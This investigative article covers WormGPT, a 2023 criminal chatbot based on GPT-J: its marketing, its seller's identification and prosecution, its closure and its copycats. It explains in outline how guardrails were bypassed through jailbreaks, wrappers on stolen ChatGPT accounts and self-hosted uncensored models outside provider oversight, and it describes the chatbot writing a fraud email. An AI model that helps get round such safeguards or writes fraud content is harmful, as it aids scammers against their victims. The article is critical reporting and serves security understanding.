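# The August 2023 shutdown of WormGPT and the tools that copied it

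## What WormGPT was and how it was sold, March to July 2023

WormGPT was a chatbot that a seller calling himself Last offered on cybercrime forums from June to August 2023 as a ChatGPT without restrictions. Customers paid monthly or yearly, typed in requests, and received text or code in reply. Last promoted it for "blackhat" work, meaning criminal hacking. The service lasted about six weeks and closed within about a day of an article by the journalist Brian Krebs, which named the Portuguese programmer Rafael Morais as the man behind the forum account.

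### The technology

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text, and it generates a chatbot's replies. Whether it is writing an email, an essay or code, the model estimates which token (a word or a piece of one) is most likely to follow the text so far, adds a token, and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

The companies that run the best-known chatbots use guardrails, which are training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, describes both at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The company trained its models on human feedback and on the results of deliberate attempts to make them misbehave, and runs a separate checker that screens content.

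Criminals had several ways around a model's guardrails in 2023. One was a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model ignore them. Forum users traded jailbreaks, and OpenAI kept disabling them. Another was a wrapper, a product that passes its customers' requests to someone else's model, often with a jailbreak added. The Daily Beast's *Inside the Underground World of Black Market AI Chatbots* explained that a custom interface can make ChatGPT look like a new chatbot. The third was an uncensored model, which answers requests without refusing. A seller can adapt such a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Fine-tuning takes data and computing power, while a prompt costs almost nothing, and Lin and colleagues found that most of the criminal services they studied relied on prompts.

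ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can check each request, refuse it or close the user's account. When a model's maker releases it for download, anyone who has its weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, can run it on a private machine. The maker doesn't see the requests and has no account to close. The CyberWire reported that running a model this way removes the checks a hosted service applies.

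GPT-J 6B, the model Last said he used, was one of these. EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, released it in 2021 and published both its code and its trained weights. According to InfoQ (2021), it has six billion parameters, or weights, took about five weeks to train on 800 gigabytes of text, and performed about as well as a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 of similar size. The model's public description, Hugging Face's *GPT-J 6B*, puts it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the software. Loading the model takes only a few lines of code. The main obstacle was the price of a computer powerful enough to run it, according to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*.

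In its description of GPT-J on Hugging Face, EleutherAI warned that the model might produce harmful or offensive text and advised against deploying it to the public without fine-tuning, supervision or moderation. Nothing in the release enforced that advice. EleutherAI also explained that GPT-J does not respond to prompts the way ChatGPT does, because it was not trained on human feedback to follow instructions. Last therefore had few guardrails, if any, to remove, but the raw model could not behave like a chatbot.

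### From announcement to sale

In March 2023 Last announced on HackForums, a long-running English-language forum, that WormGPT was in development. *Hype vs. Reality*, a study by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, lists his stated aims as fast and stable replies, unlimited characters, no censorship and a strong focus on privacy. He later said that work had begun in February. LevelBlue's *WormGPT and FraudGPT* dates the origin to March 2021. That cannot be right, because WormGPT was built on GPT-J, which EleutherAI had not yet released.

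WormGPT went on sale on HackForums on 28 June 2023. The launch post, which Krebs on Security (2023) reproduced, advertised an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". WormGPT became famous, but it was not the first product of its type. Lin and colleagues found a HackForums listing from 12 April for CodeGPT, a cheap set of jailbreak prompts.

On 14 July, Last advertised WormGPT on Exploit, a prominent Russian-speaking forum, under the name Laste. He wrote in English there too. By then he was also selling a second version, which had better privacy and formatting and let users switch between models. LevelBlue reports that he reserved this version for yearly subscribers.

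Last's promise of unlimited characters may have meant that he set no cap on the length of messages or on use. If he meant that the model could process a text of any length at once, GPT-J could not have done so unaided. It can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 English words, and it loses anything earlier in a conversation.

*Dark AI tools*, an investigation by the security company Outpost24, has the clearest list of prices. It lists Last's prices alongside those of Darkstux, a second seller who was probably the tool's developer.

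| Access | Last | Darkstux |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | €100 | $90 |
| 3 months | not listed | $230 |
| 6 months | not listed | $500 |
| 1 year | €550 | $850 |
| Private installation | €5,000 | not listed |

Other reports gave slightly different prices. PC Gamer's *'ChatGPT's evil twin' WormGPT is devoid of morals* gave €60 a month, LevelBlue gave €60 to €100, and Lin and colleagues gave €109.

The €550 price covered a full year, or about €46 a month. More than two years after the launch, Big Think wrote that users paid upwards of €500 a month, but no listing supports this. The mistake probably comes from Krebs on Security, which reported that licences cost €500 to €5,000 without saying how long they lasted.

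### SlashNext's test

Most of WormGPT's reputation as a dangerous tool comes from one email. In July 2023 SlashNext, an email security company, obtained access to the chatbot and tested it on business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a manager or supplier and asks for a payment by email. The team asked for a message that would press an account manager into paying a fake invoice, and SlashNext judged the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning". Daniel Kelley, a former black hat hacker working with the company, described the test in a post that survives in syndication as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT*. News outlets repeated the phrases, and Warminsky used "remarkably persuasive" in the headline of *By criminals, for criminals*.

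The post shows that WormGPT would write a fraudulent email on request, but it offers little support for the adjectives SlashNext used to describe that email. SlashNext reported a single request and graded the answer itself. It did not try the same request on ChatGPT or plain GPT-J, and it gave no measure of success, such as how many readers the email deceived or whether a spam filter caught it. The post ends by offering a demonstration of SlashNext's own product against this type of fraud.

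LevelBlue came closer to a comparison by giving ChatGPT the requests shown in WormGPT's advertising and in SlashNext's post. ChatGPT refused to write the phishing email when asked directly, but wrote a usable one after LevelBlue's analyst reworded the request. When the analyst presented the task as legitimate, ChatGPT also produced a script with the functions shown in one of the WormGPT adverts. The analyst saw little difference between the two tools for these samples, although ChatGPT still refused openly malicious requests. LevelBlue had no access to WormGPT, so it could only compare ChatGPT's answers with published examples. The seller, Last, had picked most of them, and the comparison would have favored WormGPT if he chose his best.

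Buyers seem to have been less impressed than SlashNext. In *Inside the Rise of ‘Dark’ AI Tools*, a GovInfoSecurity article dated 17 August, Schwartz (2023) wrote that apart from the phishing email "reviewers suggested the tool underdelivered", though he did not name them. The Hustle quoted a forum customer who called WormGPT "not worth any dime". This evidence is thin, and an anonymous complaint on a criminal forum may come from a competitor, but both accounts agree with LevelBlue's comparison.

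A proper measurement would have looked more like Lin and colleagues' test of nine other criminal chatbots. They gave each service 31 malicious prompts, three times over, and recorded whether the code compiled, whether the emails were readable and whether detection tools caught the output. WormGPT is missing from the results because the researchers paid for it through a WormGPT website that promised automatic access by email, but never received access. It is also unknown how far anyone used the tool in real attacks, according to Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*.

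### A custom model or a wrapper?

Last insisted that WormGPT was not a wrapper around ChatGPT, though many of the chatbots that followed it onto the forums probably were. In his HackForums thread, he called ChatGPT jailbreaks unreliable and described WormGPT as a fully customised system that was not subject to OpenAI's limits. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) describes a July exchange in which a potential buyer pressed him for details. Last replied that the model was GPT-J and that its training data came from several sources, with a focus on malware. He also said that users found it better at correcting errors than GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

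He never published that data or let anyone inspect it, and SlashNext was told that the data sets would stay confidential. In August Morais told Krebs on Security that the service had run on GPT-J 6B from the start and had "no difference from any other uncensored AI" except for the size of its data set.

Sancho and Ciancaglini nevertheless concluded that WormGPT was most likely the only real custom language model mentioned on HackForums. They based this on how sellers behaved. WormGPT had months of announced development and a seller who answered technical questions, while its rivals, including FraudGPT, appeared several at a time within days, with vague descriptions and no proof that they worked. Kelley, who had used WormGPT, told The Daily Beast that it was the only malicious chatbot he had encountered that he felt ran on a genuine custom model.

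Others have been more careful. Sophos wrote that WormGPT was "purportedly" based on GPT-J, and LevelBlue said it had no proof the product was genuine. Lin and colleagues group WormGPT with the fine-tuned services when they compare prices, but they leave its underlying technology blank in their table of services because they had no sample to examine.

An untuned copy of GPT-J does not follow instructions the way ChatGPT does, yet SlashNext gave WormGPT an instruction and received a finished email. This is indirect evidence that either someone had trained GPT-J further or another model wrote the email. The second explanation is possible because the seller advertised "multiple AI models" without naming them. The original service was most likely GPT-J with some fine-tuning. Nobody outside the project has been able to check how much fine-tuning there was or whether the malware data affected the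 answers.

### Last and Darkstux

Last did not work alone, but accounts of his role differ. On 15 July he told a user on Exploit that the developer was "thinking of buying the whole project", and Outpost24 took this as confirmation that a group was behind WormGPT and that Last only sold it. Krebs on Security described him as both the core developer and the frontman. Morais himself claimed about a third of the work and credited other coders with the rest.

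The day after Last's remark, a new Telegram channel began offering WormGPT and warning customers against scammers. Its administrator used the name Darkstux, and a website promoting the tool sent buyers to the same channel. On 21 July Last opened his own Telegram channel. He wrote "We don't have any website" and recognised only his two threads on HackForums and Exploit. He called all others "resellers or scammers".

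Outpost24 sees a realistic possibility that Last sold the project to Darkstux and that both men then continued to sell access. The timing fits, and both channels shut on the same day in August. But Last's statement of 21 July would be odd to write about a business partner who had just bought the product, and Outpost24 says the link between the two channels is unclear. A quarrel over the sale, or an impostor taking advantage of Last's post, would explain the evidence about as well.

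The confusion made it hard for customers to tell which seller had a working product. The website that took payment from Lin and colleagues may have had no connection to Last, in which case their loss is not evidence against the service he ran.

WormGPT was carelessly run. On 21 July, a customer posted the address of the interface through which it received requests. Outpost24 found that the interface required no password, so anyone with the address could use the chatbot without paying. On Telegram, Last had been sharing screenshots of the customer login panel with the server's address blacked out, but Outpost24 recovered enough of the digits to identify the server.

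## How Krebs identified Rafael Morais, and how Morais defended the tool

Last was careless about his identity, as he was about his server. Brian Krebs traced Last's HackForums account to Rafael Morais and published the name with an interview on 8 August 2023. Krebs used a feature of the forum, a web search and public social media profiles, none of which required special access.

### From a forum account to a name

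Shortly after joining HackForums in early 2021, Last told several members that his name was Rafael and that he was from Portugal. On its own this is weak evidence, because people on criminal forums have good reason to lie about themselves and Rafael is a common name. The timing makes it more credible, because Last said it more than two years before WormGPT went on sale, when few people had any reason to look for him.

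The next link came from HackForums' own records, which let people check whether a user was previously tied to another account. Krebs on Security reported that Last had used many pseudonyms since starting out under an unusual nickname. This history is stronger evidence than anything Last said about himself, because the forum kept it. It can't prove that the same person was behind every name, because forum accounts sometimes change hands.

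Krebs then searched for the nickname on Google. The first result was a TikTok account with the same name, which pointed to the Instagram account of a Rafael Morais from Porto, in northwest Portugal. This step was the most open to error, because anyone can register a nickname on TikTok and a rival could have set up the account to embarrass a stranger. But Morais had the same first name and country that Last had given in 2021, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

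Morais removed most of the remaining doubt himself. When Krebs reached him through Instagram and Telegram, he answered as the man who ran WormGPT. "You can ask me anything," he said. "I'm an open book." Someone wrongly identified would have had good reason to deny it. Krebs didn't describe any further check, such as asking Morais to post a message from Last's account, so the identification depends on the public traces and Morais's own word. These fit together well, as Last had been selling malware on the forum since at least August 2022, and Morais said he had sold black hat products until a few months before the interview.

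Outpost24 lists the same early nickname among Last's aliases, but this is probably not an independent identification, because the entry carries the same footnote as Outpost24's account of Krebs's article.

### The interview

Morais was 23 and had recently earned a degree in information technology. He told Krebs that he started working on computers at 13 and soon began looking for security flaws, hoping to make a living by reporting them to software companies. He called some of this early work "greyhat", meaning between legal and criminal hacking. He began using hacking forums in 2017, when money was short, and at first sold products he described as "not blackhat yet". He said he turned to black hat sales in 2019 and that WormGPT was his way back to white hat work.

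Morais admitted to years of black hat selling without blaming anyone else, which makes him more believable on some points than if he had flatly denied it. His claims about WormGPT are harder to accept, partly because he was still selling it.

Morais said he did 30 to 35 percent of the work. This matters less for judging his defence than it might seem, because the advertisements appeared under Last's name even if others wrote most of the code.

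Morais said that roughly 200 customers had paid to use WormGPT, but he denied doing it for money. He said he had found the project interesting at first and was now maintaining it "just to help" the community. This is difficult to believe, because if each customer had bought a single month at Last's listed price of €100, they would have paid a total of €20,000 in about six weeks. Morais also said that the model had become five or six times better at learning and answering accurately since its release, but he offered no test results.

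### "Uncensored, not blackhat"

At the end of July, the WormGPT channel on Telegram had carried a complaint that the media portrayed the service unfairly, along with the line "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" Morais made much the same argument to Krebs, and parts of it are good.

Morais's best argument was that WormGPT gave its customers only what they could get elsewhere, from another uncensored model or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak. LevelBlue's comparison with ChatGPT also suggests this. A reader commenting under the Krebs on Security article asked how WormGPT could have any customers when people could run uncensored models at home on an ordinary desktop computer. By this reasoning, if it is lawful to use such a model, it is hard to see why it should be a crime to rent one out with a convenient interface.

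Morais also listed lawful uses. His team had used WormGPT to fix possible security flaws in its website's database, and he said that customers could use it to set up firewalls, analyse networks or do mathematics. A few researchers were already using it for white hat work, and the Telegram channel invited others to test the tool and judge it for themselves. Someone who defends a network may need to ask how a piece of malware works, and a model with strict guardrails may refuse to answer.

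According to the channel, the name "blackhatgpt" on Telegram was only a joke that the media had taken literally. Last's launch post had included a disclaimer that the sellers were not responsible for customers who did "bad stuff" with the tool. A supplier of a general-purpose product can reasonably say that he does not control how each buyer uses it.

The complaint about the media had some basis. On the day Krebs published his article, Jornal Económico's *FraudGPT e Worm GPT representam “salto quântico” no cibercrime* (2023) presented the two tools to Portuguese readers as a "quantum leap" in cybercrime. No public evidence supported so strong a description of WormGPT.

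### What Last told his customers

Last's own posts are much stronger evidence against the defence. In the launch advertisement, he promised a tool for "illegal stuff", told buyers that they could easily sell the results online, and said that WormGPT gave anyone "access to malicious activity without ever leaving the comfort of their home". A supposed joke in the name of his Telegram channel can't explain those promises, and he didn't open the channel until more than three weeks after the launch.

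By the time of the interview, Morais had changed how he advertised WormGPT. The original HackForums thread was gone, and the new slogan called the tool the "Best GPT Alternative Without Limits" and stressed privacy. The change is equally consistent with a genuine shift in direction and with a seller who had noticed that journalists were reading his posts.

Last's earlier products make the innocent reading of the launch post less likely. In August 2022 he began selling Arctic Stealer, a program that steals data from infected computers and records what their users type, and he sold it for many months. He also sold a modified version of DCRat, another data stealer, and a service that disguised malware authors' code so that their customers could not copy or alter it. "I'm very experienced with malwares," he told another member. Last therefore knew the HackForums market as a seller, and knew how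 buyers there would understand a word like "blackhat". His earlier sales do not prove that WormGPT was a criminal product, and Morais admitted to a black hat past.

Last's most damaging post dates from late July, when the channel was protesting that WormGPT was not black hat. He told a forum member that he could buy WormGPT, ask it for malware, and be "99% sure" that most antivirus programs would miss the result. Krebs on Security reported that Last was making similar claims on both HackForums and Exploit. Nobody tested this claim, and it is better evidence of how he was selling the tool, even after the protests had begun, than of what the tool could do.

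Last had told the buyer in SOCRadar's account that the training data focused on malware, but Morais mentioned only its size to Krebs. Either Last had exaggerated to win a customer, or Morais left out a detail that would have made him look bad to a journalist.

Abnormal AI's *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* concludes that the claim of ethical use "didn't quite add up", given the forum and the wording of the advertisements. That judgement is fair, and perhaps mild, for WormGPT as Last sold it.

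Morais was right on the narrower point that an uncensored model isn't criminal in itself. EleutherAI broke no law by publishing GPT-J. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that often only the developer's intent and the absence of guardrails separate a harmless research tool from a dangerous one. GPT-J also lacked guardrails, so what set WormGPT apart was intent. The best public evidence of a seller's intent is usually what he tells his customers, and Morais said very little about the marketing when he defended the technology.

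### Limits on a product sold as having none

Morais told Krebs that in recent weeks the service had begun to block certain subjects, including murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. He said business email compromise would be next. WormGPT could still write such emails, he said, but most would now be incomplete. He described the service as slowly turning into "a more controlled environment".

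Morais's list of what was now forbidden did not include malware in general. It included ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but not programs that steal passwords or record keystrokes, the kind Last had sold. By Morais's description, then, the new rules did not rule out what Last was promising forum members in late July. Morais's word is also the only evidence for the blocks he did name, since nobody seems to have published a test of them before the service closed.

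The blocks are still the best sign that Morais meant some of what he said, because on HackForums they could only drive customers away. They also weaken the launch disclaimer. WormGPT was a hosted service, so the people behind it could refuse requests, much as OpenAI does. Once they had shown they could block ransomware, it was harder to argue that they had no control over what customers did.

The change took away much of the customers' reason to pay. WormGPT's main selling point was that it would not refuse requests, and Last was still advertising it as a chatbot "Without Limits", but a buyer who asked for a fraudulent invoice email might now get only part of one. An uncensored model running on the buyer's own computer would have no such rules, and a jailbreak for ChatGPT was cheaper.

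The new slogan's other claim, privacy, was also in some doubt. To block a subject, a service has to either inspect its customers' requests or train the model to refuse them, and Morais did not say which he did. Krebs ended his article by doubting whether Last's customers shared the hope of turning WormGPT into "a good thing".

### The Portuguese prosecution

Last posted a closing announcement the next day, but Morais appears to have made no public statement under his own name since the interview. RTP Madeira later reported that the Polícia Judiciária, Portugal's criminal investigation police, had detained a young man in the north of the country in an operation called Neural Kill Switch. The police described him as responsible for developing WormGPT and said they had seized the system's basic infrastructure.

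Neto (2026), in *Jovem português criou um gémeo "mau" do ChatGPT*, dates the arrest to early 2025 and says the FBI had passed the case to the Portuguese police. Neto, drawing on the newspaper Público, calls the defendant by a false name, João, and the prosecutors did not name him either. Morais had said that several people worked on WormGPT, so the link to the project does not by itself identify the defendant.

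The indictment, as Neto relays it, counted about 70 active users in August 2023, in countries including Australia, the United States, South Africa, Singapore and Israel. This need not contradict the figure of 200 that Morais gave in the interview, which included everyone who had paid since the launch. Some monthly subscriptions would have lapsed by August, and the service closed early that month. Investigators also found a document on the defendant's computer that described WormGPT's features and mentioned a possible sale for €55,000. Whoever wrote it, the document fits badly with Morais's description of the project as not about money.

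The public prosecution service (Ministério Público) filed the indictment on 12 November 2025. Its announcement, *Sabotagem informática* (2025), lists three counts of computer sabotage and a request that the court confiscate €24,290 in proceeds. The charges covered WormGPT, Wormer Maximum and "Artic Stealer", which the defendant had allegedly made, advertised and distributed between mid-2022 and August 2023. "Artic Stealer" is almost certainly the Arctic Stealer that Krebs had found in Last's sales threads.

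The wording of the charges matters for the defence Morais had offered two years earlier. The prosecutors described the programs as intended to obstruct or disrupt computer systems, so their case depended on what the programs were for. A chatbot fits that description awkwardly because it disrupts nothing until somebody runs the code it writes, which makes the seller's advertising more important as evidence of purpose. The charges also covered copies given away for free, so saying that he was not seeking profit would not have helped the defendant.

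According to Neto, he at first argued that he only supplied the tool and did not control how others used it, an argument close to the disclaimer in Last's launch post. His position began to change when other hackers asked him directly for help with more serious crimes, such as cloning credit cards. After his arrest, he admitted what he had done and cooperated with the police.

In October 2026, Laranjeira (2026) reported in *Cria um “ChatGPT do mal” e podia ter ganho milhões* that Morais would not have to go to prison. The court took into account that he had confessed, had a clean record, had cooperated, and had stopped before he knew of the investigation. Because he confessed, the case is a poor guide to how a Portuguese court would treat someone who offered an uncensored model without advertising it for crime.

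## The closure, its causes and the payments that continued

WormGPT's seller closed it himself in August 2023, more than a year before the police arrested anyone, and blamed publicity. Payments to cryptocurrency addresses associated with the WormGPT name continued for another five weeks, and it is unclear who received the money.

### The last two days

Sophos found a forum post from early August in which one of WormGPT's developers announced new restrictions on the product, and a second post, one day later, announcing the end of the project. The timing of the first post does not suggest that the team was already planning to stop.

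Accounts of the closure differ by a day. Sancho and Ciancaglini write that sales stopped on 8 August, the day Krebs published his article, and SOCRadar gives the same date. Outpost24 dates Last's announcement, which he posted on Telegram and in his forum threads, to 9 August. None of them gives an hour, so a difference in time zones could explain the gap. A message posted at 11 p.m. on 8 August in New York reaches Portugal at 4 a.m. on the 9th. Last may also have stopped selling first and announced it the next day. The order of events matters more than the date for judging the cause, and Outpost24 places the announcement after Krebs's article.

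Last then removed the videos, text pages and other material he had posted to show that the tool worked. He and Darkstux both marked their Telegram channels as closed on the day of the announcement. To Outpost24, this appeared to confirm a connection between the two men. The timing suggests that Darkstux depended on Last in some way, but he may have been only a reseller, since a reseller whose access ran through Last's server would also have had nothing left to sell.

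Outpost24 found WormGPT's customer login panel still running after the project had closed. The sales thread apparently stayed online too, since Lin and colleagues checked 25 listings for criminal chatbots up to March 2024 and reported that only FraudGPT's had disappeared.

### The farewell message

Last cited media attention as a key reason for stopping. He also wrote that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". He said anyone could get "the same, if not better, results" from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak, or similar results from GPT-J.

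This was close to the opposite of his sales pitch, which was that WormGPT was a fully customised system and ChatGPT jailbreaks were unreliable. Morais had already partly backed away from that pitch in his interview with Krebs on Security, where he compared WormGPT to a jailbroken ChatGPT but called its large data set "the game changer". The farewell message, at least as Outpost24 and Sophos quote it, did not mention the data set. If anyone could match WormGPT with GPT-J alone, the extra training on malware, which Last had described to a buyer in July, had added little or nothing.

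Both versions suited him when he gave them. While he was charging €100 a month, he needed customers to believe they couldn't get the product elsewhere. Once a journalist had named him as the maker of a criminal tool, he was better off if the tool seemed ordinary. Abnormal AI read the message as an attempt to deflect liability.

LevelBlue's comparison supports what Last wrote about jailbreaks. He overstated his point about GPT-J, since a customer who downloaded the raw model would have needed more effort to get a working chatbot.

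### Why Last closed it

Krebs's article most likely triggered the closure. Last had sold WormGPT under a nickname for six weeks, and he shut it down within about a day of the article publishing his name, age and home city. Outpost24 notes this sequence without drawing a conclusion about the cause. Morais had probably not decided to close earlier, since he talked in the interview about improving the model and blocking more subjects.

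If Morais abandoned the project because his name came out, it is strange that he talked willingly to Krebs. He hasn't explained why he did, but he may not have expected Krebs to set his friendly answers beside Last's old malware advertisements, or he may have misjudged how the article would feel once it was public.

Some evidence also supports Last's own explanation, which was bad publicity in general. According to Abnormal AI, more than 100 news websites covered WormGPT before it closed. By the end of July, complaints about the coverage were appearing on the Telegram channel, and the team had begun to restrict the chatbot. The publicity was also starting to put off buyers. Sophos reproduces a comment by a user of XSS, a Russian-language criminal forum, who thought WormGPT was best avoided because it had become so well known.

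The man selling FraudGPT began deleting his advertisements and demonstration videos for that tool and several others on 3 August, five days before Krebs's article. Krebs had not named him, and Outpost24 could not establish why he did it. If he was reacting to press coverage, Last may have been under the same pressure. But coverage had been heavy for weeks without making Last stop, so it explains his unease better than it explains when he closed WormGPT.

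The same applies to the claim that WormGPT was easy to replace, which was as true in June as in August. It may help explain why he gave up the project so readily, particularly once the new restrictions had removed much of what customers were paying for.

Police action is unlikely to have caused the closure. The case number on the Ministério Público's notice includes the year 2024, which indicates that the authorities registered the case months after WormGPT closed. This agrees with the court's view, as Laranjeira reported it, that the defendant stopped before he knew he was under investigation. He could still have feared an investigation, and an article linking him to malware sales would have given him good reason to.

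The seller may already have been uncomfortable before losing his anonymity pushed him to quit. The evidence fits this explanation, but the timing can't prove it, and the only person who has given a reason had an interest in blaming the media.

### What customers lost

Outpost24 found forum posts suggesting that some customers of the new criminal chatbots had bought yearly or lifetime licences, although none of the tools worked for more than about a month and a half. Neither WormGPT seller listed a lifetime licence, so the lifetime buyers had probably chosen one of its rivals. For ordinary WormGPT customers, the worst case was a yearly subscription bought on the first day. Someone who paid the seller Last €550 for one received 42 days of service, worth about €63 at the yearly rate, and lost the other €487. Two monthly payments would have covered the same period for €200.

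Sophos reported that one HackForums user complained that his licence had stopped working. Some users there and on XSS were sorry to see WormGPT go, while others alleged that the whole project had been a scam. That accusation is too broad, because SlashNext had received working access in July. But Last was selling yearly access to a service he could switch off at any time, and his customers had little legal recourse because the tool was criminal. No account of the closure mentions refunds.

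Outpost24 observed some forum users offering to buy the project moments after Last announced the closure. Last had already mentioned a possible sale in July.

There is no evidence that any sale went through. The police said they had seized the system's basic infrastructure when they arrested the defendant, so he seems to have kept the system, although he could have sold a copy and kept his own.

### Payments after the closure

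The best-known estimate of WormGPT's income comes from Lin and colleagues at Indiana University. They identified one Bitcoin address and one Ethereum address that they considered dedicated to WormGPT. Transfers in both currencies are public, so the researchers could look up what each address had received. They counted 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023 and valued them at $28,325, or nearly $16,000 a month.

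Lin and colleagues give each total in both coins and dollars, but the two amounts do not agree, which is a serious problem. The first five rows below are based on their numbers, and the last two use approximate market prices from the same weeks.

| | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 27 | 57 |
| Reported value | $26,783 | $1,542 |
| Average payment | $992 | $27 |
| Coins received | 0.2414 | 2.4116 |
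| Implied price of one coin | about $111,000 | about $639 |
| Market price at the time | $25,000–30,000 | $1,500–1,900 |
| Value at market price | $6,000–7,200 | $3,600–4,600 |

The paper's dollar and coin totals imply a bitcoin price of $111,000, which had never been reached when the researchers finished the paper in 2024. The coin totals are more likely to be right, because payments are publicly recorded in bitcoin and dollar figures have to be converted. If so, the two addresses received between $10,000 and $12,000, less than half the published sum.

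The advertised prices support the same conclusion. The average Bitcoin payment of $992 is higher than the $850 Darkstux charged for a full year. A few private installations at €5,000 each could have raised that average, but they can't explain the Ethereum figure, which is too low. A total of $1,542 would have paid for at most 17 months of access at $90 a month, so at least 40 of the 57 Ethereum payments would have been too small to buy a single month. Yet Lin and colleagues say they checked that the amounts matched the selling prices. At market rates, the averages become roughly $250 in Bitcoin and $70 in Ethereum, much closer to the prices of three months and one month of WormGPT.

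Neither the published revenue total nor the corrected one is a good test of Morais's figure of 200 customers. The two addresses show 84 payments, some of which may be renewals by the same person, and none from the first three weeks of sales. The sellers may well have used other addresses. If 200 customers had each paid for one month, revenue would have been €20,000, or about $22,000 at the time. The published total is somewhat above that, and the corrected one is about half of it.

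The dates fit less well with Last being the recipient. Payments continued until 12 September, five weeks after he closed the service on 8 August. Lin and colleagues describe WormGPT as active from July to September, which suggests that they treated whatever was on sale after the closure as the same product. They do not separate payments made before the closure from those made after it, so it is impossible to tell how much people paid for WormGPT after it had closed.

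### Who was taking the money

Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but received nothing. Their references identify the website they paid through as a checkout page headed "WormGPT v4 is here!". It ran on BTCPay Server, a program for taking cryptocurrency payments. In July, Last had advertised a second version but is not known to have sold a fourth. The researchers also paid for FraudGPT through a checkout page on the same payment host and again received nothing. Unrelated shops can share a host, so this is only a weak hint that one person ran both.

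The paper's references include three other WormGPT pages. One is Last's HackForums thread with the slogan about privacy and no limits. Another is a forum discussion of the closure, where several people reported paying for WormGPT and getting no access. The third is a shop whose name closely resembles one of the aliases that Outpost24 lists for WormGPT's sellers. The shop may have belonged to someone in the original group, or to an impostor who copied a name that buyers would recognise. It and the "v4" shop were still online in June 2024, ten months after the closure.

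The money in the case study may therefore have gone to Darkstux or to impostors rather than to Last. The first recorded payment came on 20 July, more than three weeks after Last began selling but only four days after Darkstux's channel appeared. The next day, Last publicly denied having any website. Both facts make it more likely that Darkstux or an unconnected shop owned the addresses, though Last could have switched to new ones in July. Lin and colleagues had agreed not to unmask sellers and did not try to find out who controlled the addresses.

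The Portuguese case does not settle the question. The €24,290 that prosecutors wanted to confiscate looks similar to the published $28,325, but it covered three programs and went back to mid-2022. The prosecutors also said the defendant's activity ended in August 2023, so they did not accuse him of selling anything in September, when the addresses were still receiving money.

Kaspersky's *WormGPT mimicking phishing scams surface on the darknet* (2023) describes websites and advertisements, on darknet forums and in Telegram channels, that appeared to offer criminals fake access to WormGPT. Their designs and prices varied, as did their payment methods. Some asked for cryptocurrency, as Last had, while others took credit cards or bank transfers. Buyers who entered their card details risked losing more than the subscription price.

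SOCRadar later found a site openly selling subscriptions at the web address that had sent buyers to Darkstux's channel in July 2023. SOCRadar reported no verifiable connection between the site and the original developer. Darkstux was probably that developer, so the shared address is a possible link, but a weak one, because a web address can change owners without any visible sign.

### The investigation in Portugal

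The Portuguese prosecution is the only publicly known criminal case over the original WormGPT. RTP Madeira reported that officers searched homes and other premises on the day of the arrest, and that a court in Porto began questioning the suspect that afternoon. The authorities kept the file secret at that stage. When he was indicted in November 2025, he was not in custody but had to report to the authorities every week.

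The police also seized cryptocurrency worth about six units of Solana, a smaller rival to Bitcoin and Ethereum. That would have been roughly $1,000 at 2025 prices, a small part of what prosecutors said he had earned. The Ministério Público published no payment addresses, so outsiders cannot compare its evidence with the transfers that Lin and colleagues counted.

The indictment charged one person, although Morais had told Krebs that other coders did most of the work. No charges against Darkstux, those coders or any customer have become public. Investigators may know who they are, particularly because the defendant cooperated.

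## Rivals, copies and later tools using the name, July 2023 to 2026

WormGPT had imitators before it closed. On 22 July 2023, more than two weeks before Last stopped selling, another seller began advertising criminal AI services on Telegram. By the end of the month WormGPT had at least five rivals, though most were probably wrappers or scams. From 2024 other sellers offered models from well-known AI companies under the WormGPT name.

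### The rivals of July and August 2023

The Telegram seller's first posts did not name a product. According to Sancho and Ciancaglini, he listed tasks such as writing malicious code and building phishing websites, claimed more than 3,000 successful users, and asked $90 a month, the price Darkstux was charging for WormGPT. He first named his products on 27 July, offering FraudGPT at $90 a month, DarkBARD at $100 and DarkBERT at $110. He also sold DarkGPT for a single payment of $200. He said he was only a reseller, and he never explained clearly how the four differed.

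The figure of 3,000 users is hard to believe for a service that did not yet have a name. Morais claimed about 200 customers for WormGPT, which was much better known. On 3 August the Telegram seller began deleting all traces of his products, but Lin and colleagues still found DarkBARD and DarkBERT on darknet markets that month, at slightly lower prices.

Three more tools came from unrelated sellers. WolfGPT's seller advertised it in Arabic on 28 July as better than both WormGPT and ChatGPT. XXXGPT followed a day later at $90 a month, supposedly with a team of five experts behind it. On 9 August, within about a day of WormGPT's closure, someone offered Evil-GPT as a $10 alternative.

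Sancho and Ciancaglini doubted that the Telegram seller had four new language models, partly because of the cost of computing power for each one. Even for FraudGPT, the best known of the four, they found only promotional text and demonstration videos. They thought the tools most likely passed requests to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts, with jailbreaks added. DarkBERT was already the name of a legitimate research model that a company had trained on dark web text and kept for its own use.

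The other three looked no better. For WolfGPT, the researchers found one screenshot and the code of a possibly unrelated ChatGPT wrapper. For XXXGPT, they found a single post with no feedback from users. A forum member who tried Evil-GPT reported that it needed a key to OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to a model, so it too was a wrapper. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought $10 might still be a bargain if it bought working jailbreaks and an OpenAI account that nobody could trace to the buyer.

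### What Lin and colleagues bought

Lin and colleagues tried to buy the products. They searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings dated November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these advertised criminal AI services, and they covered 14 different services. One seller had posted 11 of the 25, so the market was smaller than the number of listings suggested.

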